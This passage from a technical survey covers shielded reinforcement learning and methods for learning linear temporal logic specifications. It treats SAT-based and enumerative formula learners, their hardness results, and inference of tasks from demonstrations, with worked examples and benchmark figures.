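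The shield keeps the agent inside the winning region of the GR(1) game, so the agent can still achieve its liveness goals from every state it visits, but the shield does not make the agent pursue them. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine could always be able to rescue divers and never rescue any.

A repair also removes some liveness goals. In the Seaquest test, oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen, but removed two of the goals for rescuing divers. With the adaptive shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen in the test episodes, while a fixed shield synthesised from the original specification failed in all of them.

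### Overcaution and dependence

Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all their experiments, although a shield could make an agent too cautious to achieve much. In the smaller grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, but a shielded agent did. Georgescu and colleagues found a similar result in Seaquest. When the oxygen ran out faster, agents trained with two methods for limiting violations kept the submarine safe but earned average rewards of only 20 and 22, compared with 59 for agents with the adaptive shield.

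Enforcing safety sometimes reduces reward. In the mine, the unshielded agent earned more reward than the agent with the adaptive shield because it could break the rules. Classical shields can also be extremely restrictive in random environments. In the corridor, one allowed only 2% of an agent's actions. The shield built from logs allowed ten times as many, but only because the designers accepted a 10% risk of an accident.

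The evidence that agents become dependent on their shields is stronger. If an agent gets the reward for the replacement action after each correction, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Penalties discourage unsafe proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still make them. They conclude that a correcting shield has to stay active after training, with or without penalties. An agent that picks from a list of safe actions never tries the others, so it cannot learn from experience why they are dangerous.

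Adding the shield only after training avoids this kind of dependence but usually lowers performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared adding the shield during and after training on systems such as a cruise control and an oil pump. The agents trained with a shield performed better because they had learned strategies that worked within its limits. The shield's corrections disrupted the other agents more, since their strategies could conflict with it. Agents trained with a shield can still need it afterward. In the mine test, the adaptive shield replaced 19% of the trained agent's actions.

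## Finding the smallest formula that separates good runs from bad, 2018 to 2026

Shields and synthesised controllers both enforce a rule that someone has written. If there is no written rule but someone can mark recorded runs as good or bad, a program can look for a formula that is true of every good run and false of every bad one. Earlier mining tools looked only for rules that fit a template. In 2018 Neider and Gavran published a method that searches all of LTL without templates, and researchers have since used it as a baseline for faster learners.

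### Why some formula always fits

Some formula always fits if no trace is both good and bad. Let φ(α, β) describe the good trace α at the first step where it differs from the bad trace β. These descriptions can be combined into one formula that fits the whole sample:

⋁ over good α ( ⋀ over bad β φ(α, β) )

With 100 good and 100 bad traces, this formula combines up to 10,000 descriptions of single steps. It fits every trace but doesn't explain what separates the good ones from the bad, so a fit alone is no evidence that a formula is the intended rule. Neider and Gavran therefore look for a smallest formula that fits. They measure size by counting different subformulas, so G(r → F g) has size 5, counting r, g, F g, r → F g and the whole formula.

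### The search as a set of constraints

Their method uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. For a given size n, the method writes constraints that have a solution exactly when some formula of size n fits the sample. It starts with n = 1 and increases n until the solver finds a solution, then reads the formula off that solution. The search always ends because the long formula above fits the sample, so n never has to exceed that formula's size.

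The unknown formula has n nodes, one for each subformula. The children of a node always have smaller numbers than the node itself, so node 1 is an atomic proposition and node n is the whole formula. The solver chooses values for these variables:

- label(i, λ): node i has the label λ, which is an atomic proposition or an operator.
- left(i, j) and right(i, j): node j is the left or right child of node i. An operator with one argument uses only the left child.
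- y(i, t): the subformula at node i is true at step t. Each trace has its own set of these variables.

One group of constraints gives every node exactly one label. It also gives every node except node 1 exactly one left child and one right child, and the solver ignores any child that the node's label does not need.

Another group of constraints makes the variables y follow the meaning of the operators. Each trace consists of a beginning and a part that repeats forever. Counting the repeating part once, the trace has m steps, numbered 0 to m − 1, and the repeating part starts at step s. After step m − 1 the trace returns to step s, so truth values for these m steps are enough. If node i has the label p, y(i, t) is true exactly when p is true at step t. If node i is the negation of node j, y(i, t) is the opposite of y(j, t).

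If node i is X with child j, the constraints are

y(i, t) ↔ y(j, t + 1) for t < m − 1, and y(i, m − 1) ↔ y(j, s).

If node i is U with left child j and right child k, y(i, t) is true exactly when y(k, t′) is true at some step t′ and y(j, ·) is true at every step on the path from t to t′, excluding t′. If t comes before the repeating part, t′ can be any step from t to m − 1. If t is in the repeating part, t′ can be any step in that part. When t′ is smaller than t, the path runs from t to m − 1 and then from s to t′ − 1. When t′ equals t, the path is empty, so only y(k, t) matters.

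Finally, y(n, 0) must be true for every good trace and false for every bad one. The number of variables grows with n² and with n times the total length of the traces. The constraints can grow much faster, with n³ and the cube of each trace's length, mostly because of the rule for U.

### A request and a grant

Suppose the sample has one good trace, with a request r at step 0, a grant g at step 1 and nothing afterwards, and one bad trace, with a request at step 0 and nothing afterwards. At size 1, r is true of both traces and g is false of both. At size 2, the solver can label node 1 with g and node 2 with X. The variables y then have these values, with 1 for true:

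| Node | Good, step 0 | Good, step 1 | Good, step 2 (repeats) | Bad, step 0 | Bad, step 1 (repeats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: g | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: X g | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula X g is true at step 0 of the good trace and false at step 0 of the bad one, so it separates the two traces. F g also separates them, and the solver may return either.

Both formulas require a grant even if nobody makes a request. A second good trace, in which nothing ever happens, rules them out. A formula that fits all the traces must now contain both r and g. Without g it cannot separate the good trace with a request from the bad trace, and without r it cannot separate the empty trace from the bad one. At size 3, a formula can only join r and g with a single operator, and no operator works. At size 4, three formulas fit: r → F g, r → X g and r → (r U g).

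The intended rule, G(r → F g), also fits, but it has size 5, so the learner does not return it. The three smaller formulas apply only to a request at step 0, and the sample contains no other requests. A bad trace with an unanswered request at step 1 would rule out all three. G(r → F g) would then tie for the smallest formula that fits with others, including G(r → X g) and F r → F g, which says that if a request occurs at some point, so does a grant. To rule out these two, the engineer needs a good trace in which a grant takes more than one step to arrive and a bad trace in which a second request goes unanswered after the first is granted.

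Neider and Gavran's method does not rank formulas of the same size, but the user can ask for more solutions. An engineer who sees both r → F g and r → X g can work out which missing trace would distinguish them. The user can also restrict the shape of the formula. If the whole formula must start with G, even the three-trace sample can yield G(r → F g), though G(r → X g) is the same size and also fits.

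### Tests and a leader election

Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 samples, each containing about 5 to 500 traces, with ten steps stored for each trace. To make a sample, they took a common LTL pattern, such as "p never happens once q has happened", generated random traces and used the pattern to sort them into good and bad. Each trace also contained a proposition unrelated to the pattern. The learner often ran out of time on samples of more than about 200 traces.

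They also developed a faster variant that does not guarantee a smallest formula. It runs the SAT-based learner on small subsets, such as three good and three bad traces, and collects the resulting formulas until, for each pair of a good and a bad trace, at least one formula is true of the good trace and false of the bad one. A standard algorithm then arranges these formulas as yes-or-no questions in a decision tree that sorts the whole sample correctly.

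With subsets of three, this variant finished all 192 samples and averaged 21 seconds. Its formulas averaged 1.41 times the size of the SAT-based learner's, although about 70% were the same size. Subsets of ten gave smaller trees, averaging 1.2 questions instead of 3.05, but eight samples timed out. One of the questions was often the original pattern, so a few traces can be enough to find a short rule.

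Neider and Gavran also applied the SAT-based learner to the leader election protocol of Apache Zookeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems. Each server first proposes itself, then switches its support if it hears from a server with a higher number. It commits to a candidate that has the support of a majority. A testing tool from other researchers had found a schedule in which servers commit to different leaders. Neider and Gavran generated 20 traces from this schedule and 20 from a schedule in which all servers agree. They used the traces with conflicting leaders as the positive examples because they wanted to describe the failure.

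The learner returned ¬recv(2,1) U comm(1), which means that server 1 received no message from server 2 before it committed. This suggests the cause, which is that servers commit as quickly as possible and then discard later messages. (The result is not a bug in Zookeeper, because a leader without a majority cannot do anything.)

To get this answer, Neider and Gavran had to omit each server's choice of leader from the traces. Otherwise the smallest formula might have captured only the obvious difference, that two servers chose different leaders. The smallest formula describes whichever difference between two sets of runs can be expressed most briefly, so someone has to remove the uninformative differences first. They write that the experiment still took significant manual work.

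### Why the search is hard

No algorithm can find a smallest formula in polynomial time for every sample, unless P = NP. Fijalkow and Lagarde published the first results of this kind in 2021. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023), Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde covered every combination of the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨. They studied finite traces with exactly one event per step, and formulas without negation or until. Their measure of formula size, like that in most later work, counts a repeated part each time it occurs.

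If the set of possible events is fixed, learning a formula is NP-complete in any logic that contains at least one of four pairs of operators: X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨. This holds even with only two or three different events. Logics that contain none of these pairs have polynomial-time learning algorithms. If the number of different events can grow with the sample, learning is also NP-complete for F with ∨.

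The hardness proof for F with ∧ is simplest when the number of events can grow. It uses the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete: given several sets, choose as few elements as possible so that every set contains at least one of them. Take the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. The good trace is s, a, b, c, d, where s is an event that starts every trace. For each set there is a bad trace that leaves out the events in that set:

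| Set | Bad trace |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | s, c, d |
| {b, c} | s, a, d |
| {c, d} | s, a, b |

The formula F(b ∧ F c), which means "b happens and c happens later", is true of the good trace and false of every bad trace. Each bad trace lacks b or c, so {b, c} is a hitting set. In general, a chain of this form fits exactly when its events include at least one element of every set. Mascle and colleagues prove that any fitting formula made from F and ∧ can be replaced by such a chain that is no larger. A chain with k events has size 3k − 1, so an algorithm that finds the smallest formula also finds the smallest hitting set.

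The same proof shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for F with ∧ can guarantee a formula less than about ln n times as large as the smallest one, where n is the number of bad traces. For 1,000 bad traces, this factor is about 7. For X with ∧, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of 3. Fijalkow and Lagarde had claimed in 2021 that log n was the best possible factor for X with ∧, and the later paper corrects this.

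### Scarlet

These results are about the worst case, and a learner may still be fast on typical samples. But it cannot try every formula, because the number of formulas grows too quickly with size. With two events and the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, there are 658 formulas of size 5 and about 119,000 of size 8.

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) presented Scarlet, a tool that first searches for "directed" formulas, which describe facts in a fixed order. In the paper's example, a robot has to collect waste in an office and then take it to a container. The directed formula F(o ∧ F X c) means that the robot is in the office (o) at some step and at the container (c) at a later one. F p ∧ F q is not directed, because it leaves the order open, but it is equivalent to the disjunction of two directed formulas, F(p ∧ F q)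 and F(q ∧ F p).

For each directed formula and each trace, Scarlet stores the steps at which a match of the formula can end. To extend the formula, it looks up which facts occur after those steps, so it only tries sequences of facts that occur in at least one trace. Scarlet also runs the search with the good and bad traces swapped and negates the results, which gives formulas such as G ¬w, "the robot is never in the wet area".

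Scarlet then combines these formulas using ∧ and ∨. It scores each formula by the number of traces it classifies correctly, divided by the square root of its size plus one. It combines the five highest-scoring formulas with all the others, keeps combinations that improve the score, and repeats this until one classifies every trace correctly. For the robot, F(o ∧ F X c) excludes a run that visits the container first, G ¬w excludes two runs through the wet area, and their conjunction fits the whole sample. Scarlet keeps looking for smaller formulas after it finds one that fits, so it usually has an answer even if it runs out of time.

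On 256 samples with a limit of 15 minutes each, Scarlet timed out on 13, compared with 85 for Neider and Gavran's SAT-based learner and 36 for SySLite, a tool that enumerates formulas. In all 13 cases, Scarlet had found a fitting formula before time ran out. On samples where all three tools finished, Scarlet's formulas had an average size of 3.21, compared with 3.07 for the other two.

Scarlet is this fast because it leaves out part of the logic. It has no until operator, so Raha and colleagues disabled that operator in the other tools for the comparison. It also cannot put F inside G or G inside F, so it can never return the arbiter's response rule, G(r → F g), and will return some other formula if one fits the sample.

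Raha and colleagues also noticed that when earlier tests sorted random traces by a rule, a formula much smaller than the rule could often separate the resulting sample. They instead translated each rule into a finite automaton and drew good and bad traces from it, mainly to generate large samples quickly.

### Graphics processors and Bolt

In 2024 Mojtaba Valizadeh, Nathanaël Fijalkow and Martin Berger published a learner that runs on graphics processors, which can do many simple operations at once. According to Bathie and colleagues, it constructs formulas in order of size and stores each formula's truth values as a table of bits, with a row for each trace and a bit for each step. If g is true at the second and fourth steps of a four-step trace, the row for g is 0101. The row for X g is that row shifted one place left, 1010. The program can therefore compute a new formula's table from the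 tables of its parts with a few fast operations.

If two formulas have the same table, the program keeps only one. Replacing one with the other inside a larger formula does not change any truth value on the sample, so the program can still find a formula of the smallest size. The two may differ on other traces, but the sample contains no evidence for choosing between them.

There are too many formulas to continue this way beyond about size 8. Bathie and colleagues' own tool, Bolt, runs the same search on an ordinary processor up to size 8, then uses only ∧ and ∨ to combine the formulas it has found. Since these operators do not refer to later steps, Bolt can discard everything except the first bit of each row, which records whether the formula is true of the whole trace. Many formulas then become indistinguishable, which reduced their number by an average factor of 3.54 in a test on 780 tasks.

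The remaining problem is called Boolean set cover. Each formula is true of some set of traces, and Bolt has to combine these sets into exactly the set of good traces. Suppose there are three good and three bad traces. The formula φ1 is true of only the first two good traces, φ2 is true of only the third good trace and the first bad one, and φ3 is true of only the third good trace and the second bad one. No single formula separates the good traces from the bad, but φ1 ∨ (φ2 ∧ φ3) does. A solution exists exactly when, for every pair of a good and a bad trace, some formula is true of the good one and false of the bad one. Neider and Gavran's decision trees have the same condition.

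Boolean set cover is NP-complete, so Bolt uses an approximate method. For each size, it keeps the 100 combinations that classify the most traces correctly. It discards a formula if it finds another that is no larger and classifies at least the same traces correctly. If it still has no solution at a certain size, it splits the good or the bad traces in half and solves each half separately. It joins the two results with ∨ if it split the good traces and with ∧ if it split the bad ones.

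Bathie and colleagues gave each tool 60 seconds per task. The graphics-processor learner cannot handle traces of 64 or more steps, so they compared it with Bolt on the shorter traces only. The table shows how many tasks each tool solved:

| Tasks | Scarlet | Bolt | Graphics processor (short traces) | Bolt (short traces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,468 of 15,595 | 14,374 | 10,948 of 11,038 | 10,259 |
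| Ordered sequence | 1,188 of 2,160 | 2,160 | 1,440 of 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Subset | 1,304 of 1,800 | 1,082 | 1,174 of 1,200 | 710 |
| Hamming | 3 of 500 | 304 | 308 of 320 | 284 |

The ordered-sequence tasks use chains of the until operator, which Scarlet does not have. In the subset tasks, several events must all happen, in any order, which suits Scarlet's directed formulas. Overall, Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were no larger in 98% of cases. The graphics-processor learner solved more of the tasks that it could run.

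A tool solves a task in this comparison if it returns any formula that fits the sample, even if a different formula produced the traces. In the Hamming tasks, the bad traces are copies of a single good trace with a few bits changed, so a fitting formula mainly describes that one trace. Faster search can handle more traces and find larger formulas, but it does not show that the smallest fitting formula is the intended rule.

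### Which rules examples can pin down

A set of examples fully determines a rule if every formula that fits the examples is equivalent to the rule. In full LTLf, no finite set of finite traces can do this for any rule. Suppose the longest example has 1,000 steps. LTLf can express "the trace has more than 1,000 steps" with 1,000 X's followed by "true". We can then add either "or the trace has more than 1,000 steps" or "and the trace has at most 1,000 steps" to the rule. Neither addition changes which examples satisfy the rule, but at least one changes which longer traces do.

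A few examples can identify a formula if the logic is more restricted. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that three examples are enough to determine p ∧ X p among formulas that use only X and ∧. The good example has two steps, with p at both, and each bad example has p at only one of its two steps. If ∨ is also allowed, these examples are no longer enough, because (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits them too.

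For every combination of the usual operators, it is known whether each formula can be uniquely identified by a finite set of finite traces. Only six combinations, and the smaller ones contained in them, have this property. None of the six includes until or has both ∧ and ∨. One of the more useful ones has X, ∧ and an operator for "at some later step".

F with ∧ does not have this property. For example, no finite set of finite traces can distinguish F(p ∧ q) from all the formulas F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ …))), in which p and q alternate. If p and q are ever true together in a trace, F(p ∧ q) and all the alternating formulas are true. If they are never true together, F(p ∧ q) is false, and so is any alternating formula that is long enough, because a finite trace can alternate only finitely many times. A single infinite trace in which p and q alternate forever rules out all the alternating formulas.

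Other formulas need example traces that continue after an infinite number of steps. For instance, a trace in which nothing happens for infinitely many steps and then p happens satisfies F p, but does not satisfy "p happens within n steps" for any n. With such traces, finite sets of examples can identify every formula made from F, ∧ and ∨, although the sets may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

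No log contains a trace like this, so ten Cate and colleagues also introduced schematic examples, which are patterns that stand for infinitely many finite traces. Two patterns determine F(p ∧ q), even in full LTLf with these two propositions. One covers all traces in which p and q hold together at some step, and the other covers all other traces. If we replace p and q with g1 and g2 and swap the labels, the same patterns determine mutual exclusion. But an engineer who can write these patterns already knows the rule, and writing them is nearly the same as writing the rule itself.

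A learner can succeed with ordinary examples by trying all formulas in a fixed order, smallest first, and returning the first that fits, as Gold's learner does for automata. A finite sample is enough if it rules out every earlier formula that is not equivalent to the intended one. After that, more correct examples will not change the answer. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has such a sample for a suitable learner. But someone who does not know the intended formula cannot tell whether a given sample is enough.

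### Wrong labels and faulty recordings

The methods described so far assume that every label is correct. A single wrong label can force the learner to return a larger formula that treats the mislabeled trace as an exception. If the same trace appears with both labels, no formula fits. The usual solution is to choose an error rate ε and look for a smallest formula that misclassifies at most that share of the traces. Jean-Raphaël Gaglione and colleagues adapted the SAT-based method by letting the solver violate some of the constraints that come from the labels. Scarlet only needs to be changed to accept a formula as soon as its error rate is at most ε.

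Raha and colleagues compared these two methods on their 256 samples with error rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and Scarlet was faster. They measured running times and the number of samples solved, but did not report how often either tool found the original rule.

Allowing some error also lets the learner ignore rare but correct examples. Suppose that in 50 traces of the arbiter, one good run has no requests or grants, every other good run has a grant, and no bad run has one. F g then misclassifies one trace, or 2%. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the learner can return F g, even though that trace shows that a good run doesn't always need a grant.

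Sometimes the label is right but the recording is wrong, for example because a sensor missed a request. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) assume that at most k of the true-or-false values in each trace are wrong. For each recorded trace, they list all traces that differ from it in at most k values, then look for a formula that classifies at least one trace in each list correctly. A trace with ten steps and three propositions has 30 values, so its list has 31 traces for k = 1 and 466 for k = 2.

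The method did not recover the exact rule in any of the ten test cases where the true rule was known. In four of them, the rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. Three times the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature. When the rule was F x, it returned x.

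Fahim and colleagues consider their formulas closer to the true rules than those produced by Gaglione's method, but they had no measure of closeness and describe the results as preliminary. In nine of the ten cases, the learned formula was smaller than the true rule. The tests allowed for errors in the recordings and let the formula misclassify between 14% and 25% of the traces. Each allowance lets more formulas fit, so the smallest one can only stay the same size or shrink.

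## Inferring a task from demonstrations, 2017 to 2026

A person who shows a robot how to do a task produces only good traces. Chou, Ozay and Berenson point out in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* that asking for bad traces can be unsafe, because the demonstrator would have to deliberately drop a fragile object or crash into an obstacle.

As in Gold's theorem, good traces alone never rule out a formula that permits everything, such as "true". Demonstrators also make mistakes, so the intended rule may not fit every demonstration. Researchers have compensated for the lack of bad traces by making assumptions about how demonstrators behave, so the accuracy of the learned rule depends on those assumptions.

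### Rules and rewards

Most research on learning from demonstrations infers a reward function or a policy rather than a rule. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a reward, usually the sum of the rewards of the states visited, and looks for the rewards that best explain the behaviour. The maximum-entropy version adds no assumptions about the demonstrator beyond what the data require, which makes it robust to imperfect demonstrations. A reward can express matters of degree, such as "run as fast as possible", which a true-or-false rule cannot express directly.

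In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) argue for rules using the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot must reach a yellow tile to recharge and never touch a red one, which is lava. If it steps on a blue tile, it gets wet and must dry off on a brown tile before recharging.

A reward that depends only on the current tile cannot express the last requirement, because whether the robot may recharge depends on its past. Two bits of memory would be enough, but a learner that does not yet know the rule cannot tell which two bits to store, and adding the whole history to the state makes the number of states grow exponentially.

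Rules are also easier to combine than rewards. If two people teach the two requirements separately, the robot can join the rules with "and", and every run that satisfies the combined rule meets both requirements. To combine two rewards, someone has to choose weights, and with the wrong weights the robot will sacrifice one goal for the other.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also trained a reward for the simpler task of recharging without touching lava. A robot maximising this reward behaved correctly on the original grid, but went through lava when they removed one charging tile. A different discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, would have prevented this, but someone would have had to find it for the new grid.

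This example uses a single reward on a small grid, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. Rules also have a weakness. If lava blocks every route to a charger, every possible run violates the rule, and the rule, unlike a reward, provides no way to rank the violations.

### Templates and the size principle

Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), start with a prior probability for each candidate formula and update it with each demonstration. Their candidates are conjunctions of three kinds of clause:

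- G τ: a condition τ always holds, such as "the wrists stay away from the centrepiece".
- π → F ω: if a subtask is required (π), someone eventually completes it (ω).
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁): if subtask 1 is required, subtask 2 stays incomplete until subtask 1 is complete.

The learner only has to select which clauses belong in the formula. The prior includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. To order the subtasks, one version of the prior shuffles them and cuts the sequence at random into separate chains. Another arranges them in trees and tends to produce longer chains.

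To avoid inferring the formula "true", Shah and colleagues use a likelihood that favours restrictive formulas, a preference psychologists call the size principle. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with N clauses, its likelihood is proportional to 2^N. This is because N clauses can be true or false in 2^N combinations and only one makes the whole formula true, so a demonstration is unlikely to satisfy a long formula by chance.

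Suppose formula A requires someone to put a plate and a bowl on the table, and formula B also requires the plate to come first. A has two clauses and B has three, and the prior makes A 20 times as probable. Each demonstration in which the plate comes first doubles the odds in favour of B. After five such demonstrations, the odds favour B by 32 to 20, and after ten by 1,024 to 20, or about 51 to 1. If the order does not matter, a demonstrator who chooses at random will soon put the bowl down first, and B's probability will fall sharply.

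Doubling the odds with each demonstration is justified only if demonstrators free to choose would put the plate first about half the time. If the plates are closer to hand, ten demonstrations are weak evidence for the rule, but the model still multiplies its odds by 1,024.

Shah and colleagues compared their restrictive likelihood with one that ignores the number of clauses in a formula, using a simulated task in which an agent had to visit four points in a fixed order and avoid five threats. The likelihood that ignored the number of clauses favoured simple, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied, while the restrictive one produced formulas closer to the true task.

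*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), a longer account by the same group, describes an experiment in which six people set a dinner table 71 times in total, with up to eight pieces. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With the prior based on separate chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. The most probable formula under the prior based on trees still included an extra requirement after all 71 demonstrations, that the fork come before the spoon.

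Nobody had asked for this, but only four of the 71 demonstrations violated it. Like a specification miner with a confidence threshold below 1, the model allows some violations, so it can misclassify a common habit as a rule with a few exceptions. Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation would cancel the evidence of four compliant demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues consider extra orderings harmless because a robot that obeys them still does the task correctly. This is true as long as the robot can obey them. If the forks are still in the dishwasher, a robot that must place the fork before the spoon can place neither.

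They also applied the model to 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had marked as successes or failures on three objectives. It predicted the expert's marks better than recurrent neural networks did, although the networks had mostly learned to predict the more common outcome. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The learned formula included this limit, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and 75% of enemy fighters to be shot down. These events often accompanied success, and the learner did not distinguish them from the objective even though the data here included failures.

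### Better than chance

The factor of two is the same for every clause, whether the clause forbids a remote corner of the grid or the only doorway. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead calculate the probability that someone acting at random in this particular environment would satisfy the rule.

Kasenberg and Scheutz had a similar idea in 2017. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe it, their method looks for the LTL formula that an optimal agent would violate least compared with a random agent. The method has to combine the formula's automaton with the whole environment, which took a long time even in an environment with two states and two actions.

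Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues need only two numbers for each rule. Let d be the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and c the probability that random actions satisfy it. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the intended rule at the rate d and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible, which is the principle of maximum entropy. A trace ξ then has the probability

P(ξ) = P_random(ξ) · d/c if ξ satisfies the rule, and P_random(ξ) · (1 − d)/(1 − c) if it does not.

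For n demonstrations, this leads to the score

exp( n · [ d ln(d/c) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − c)) ] ),

where a term with a factor of 0 counts as 0. The score is 0 if d is less than c, since a demonstrator should do better than chance. Here are the scores of some possible rules for five demonstrations:

| Rule | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random runs that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
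| Anything goes | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1 |
| Easy rule | 5 of 5 | 50% | 32 |
| Hard rule | 5 of 5 | 1% | 10 billion |
| Hard rule, one mistake | 4 of 5 | 1% | 8.3 million |

"Anything goes" gets the lowest score in the table, and a hard rule beats an easy one even if one demonstrator makes a mistake.

In the experiment, the robot started with the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn from five demonstrations not to recharge while wet. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules. The search took about 95 seconds and calculated c for only 172 of them, because if one rule implies another and both fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one always scores at least as well. The winning rule was exactly the intended requirement, that whenever the robot is on a yellow tile and has ever been on a blue one, it has been on a brown one since it was last on blue.

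The score's preference for strict rules keeps the learner from choosing one that is too permissive, but it would be a serious problem with a larger set of candidates. The rule "do exactly what one of the five demonstrations did" fits all five, and random actions almost never satisfy it, so it would beat the intended rule. The learner avoids such overly strict rules only because the chosen grammar cannot express them.

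Maximum entropy also misrepresents demonstrators when the environment involves chance. Suppose a robot sometimes slips into water, which the rule forbids. The formula for P(ξ) lowers the probability of every trace with a slip, as if a competent demonstrator could choose not to slip. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) calls the resulting model overly optimistic, because it discounts slips and so does not predict that the demonstrator will correct course after one.

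The repair is to maximise causal entropy, which measures how uncertain each action is given only what has happened so far:

H = Σₜ H(actionₜ | states up to t, earlier actions).

Under this model, the demonstrator can choose actions but cannot control their random outcomes. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) uses the same principle and scores a task by how surprising the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were attempting it.

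### Paths not taken

People usually follow rules and avoid unnecessary effort. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses this tendency to generate the missing bad traces. If a demonstrator takes a long route when a much shorter one is physically possible, the shorter one must have violated the rule.

Demonstrators are not perfectly efficient, so the method assumes that each demonstration costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the cheapest permitted path, for a known δ. Any possible path that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must therefore be forbidden, and the method treats it as a bad example.

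The learner generates a small formula that fits the demonstrations, then searches for a path that satisfies it at a cost below this limit. If it finds one, it adds the path to the bad examples and generates another formula. It stops when it finds no such path for any demonstration. It tries larger formulas only when no formula of the current size works.

Suppose a robot moves along a straight corridor and must visit place 1 and then place 2. In the first demonstration, place 1 is 3 metres to the right of the start and place 2 is 5 metres, so the demonstrator walks 5 metres. This rules out "anything goes", which would allow the robot to stay where it is. With δ = 0.1, it also rules out "visit either place", which would take only 3 metres. But it does not show that the order matters, because the shortest path that visits both places passes place 1 first.

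In the second demonstration, place 1 is 4 metres to the right of the start and place 2 is 2 metres to the left. The demonstrator walks 4 metres right and then 6 metres left, 10 in total. Visiting place 2 first would have taken 8 metres. With δ = 0.1, every path shorter than 10/1.1, or about 9.1 metres, must violate the rule, so the learner infers that place 1 comes first. With δ = 0.3, the limit is about 7.7 metres, so the 8-metre path is not ruled out and the learner cannot infer the order from the detour.

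This method can therefore ignore a habit that does not lengthen the path, such as picking up the fork first when both orders are equally short. However, it can mistake an inefficient habit for a rule. If the order does not matter and the demonstrator walks 10 metres out of carelessness, a learner with δ = 0.1 treats an acceptable shorter path as a violation and infers an ordering rule that does not exist. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations, but repetition does not reveal an inefficiency that is the same every time. The method also requires every demonstration to satisfy the rule, so a single real mistake can exclude the correct formula.

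The method can learn where propositions are true as well as how the formula combines them. If a demonstrated path bends where a straight one would be more efficient, some constraint must have caused the bend, and the learner can place the boundary of a region there. Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm and a quadrotor, and later on a physical arm that moved objects on a table.

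The method provably returns the shortest consistent formula, if one exists, provided that the search for lower-cost paths never misses any. For robots with complicated dynamics, the search used in the paper can miss some, and the learner may then accept a formula that is too permissive.

### Tasks as probabilistic automata

Formulas are convenient for people, but a synthesis tool has to translate them into automata. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2025), Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues learn an automaton directly by merging states. They then use it to synthesise a controller for a robot that shares its environment with others.

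Their automaton is probabilistic. Each transition has a probability, and each accepting state has a probability that the task ends there. The probability of a trace is the product of these numbers along its path. The automaton accepts every trace whose probability is above 0, and Watanabe and colleagues interpret a higher probability as a stronger user preference.

In one task, an underwater robot must avoid coral and visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, preferably the shipwreck first. Given 1,000 traces from a known automaton, the learner recovered every state and transition, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. When the researchers moved the fish into the robot's path to the wreck, the robot visited the fish first, which the task allowed. A robot that had only copied the demonstrated route could not have adapted.

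Watanabe and colleagues also used the five demonstrations of the wet robot. In less than 0.01 seconds, their learner inferred that the robot must dry off before it charges. It also inferred that the robot must reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile, because this happened in every demonstration that included drying. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoided this second rule only because their grammar has no "next" operator. Watanabe and colleagues say that more demonstrations would remove the rule if the demonstrator did not intend it.

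A setting called α controls how readily the learner merges states. With α = 0.4, the learner produced the automaton just described. With α = 4, it merged so many states that the only remaining requirement was to reach a charger, so the robot could charge while wet. How to choose α is an open problem, so Watanabe and colleagues let the user supply a safety formula that the learned automaton must obey, which has the same effect as giving the learner unlimited bad examples.

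The simplest way to enforce safety is to learn an automaton first and then remove all unsafe traces. But the remaining probabilities at each state then have to be scaled up to add to 1, which distorts the learned preferences. The paper's preferred method enforces safety during learning. It labels every state in the tree of demonstrations with the state that the safety automaton would be in, such as "wet" or "dry", and merges two states only if their labels match. The learned automaton therefore always keeps track of whether the robot is wet, and the paper proves that it accepts no unsafe trace.

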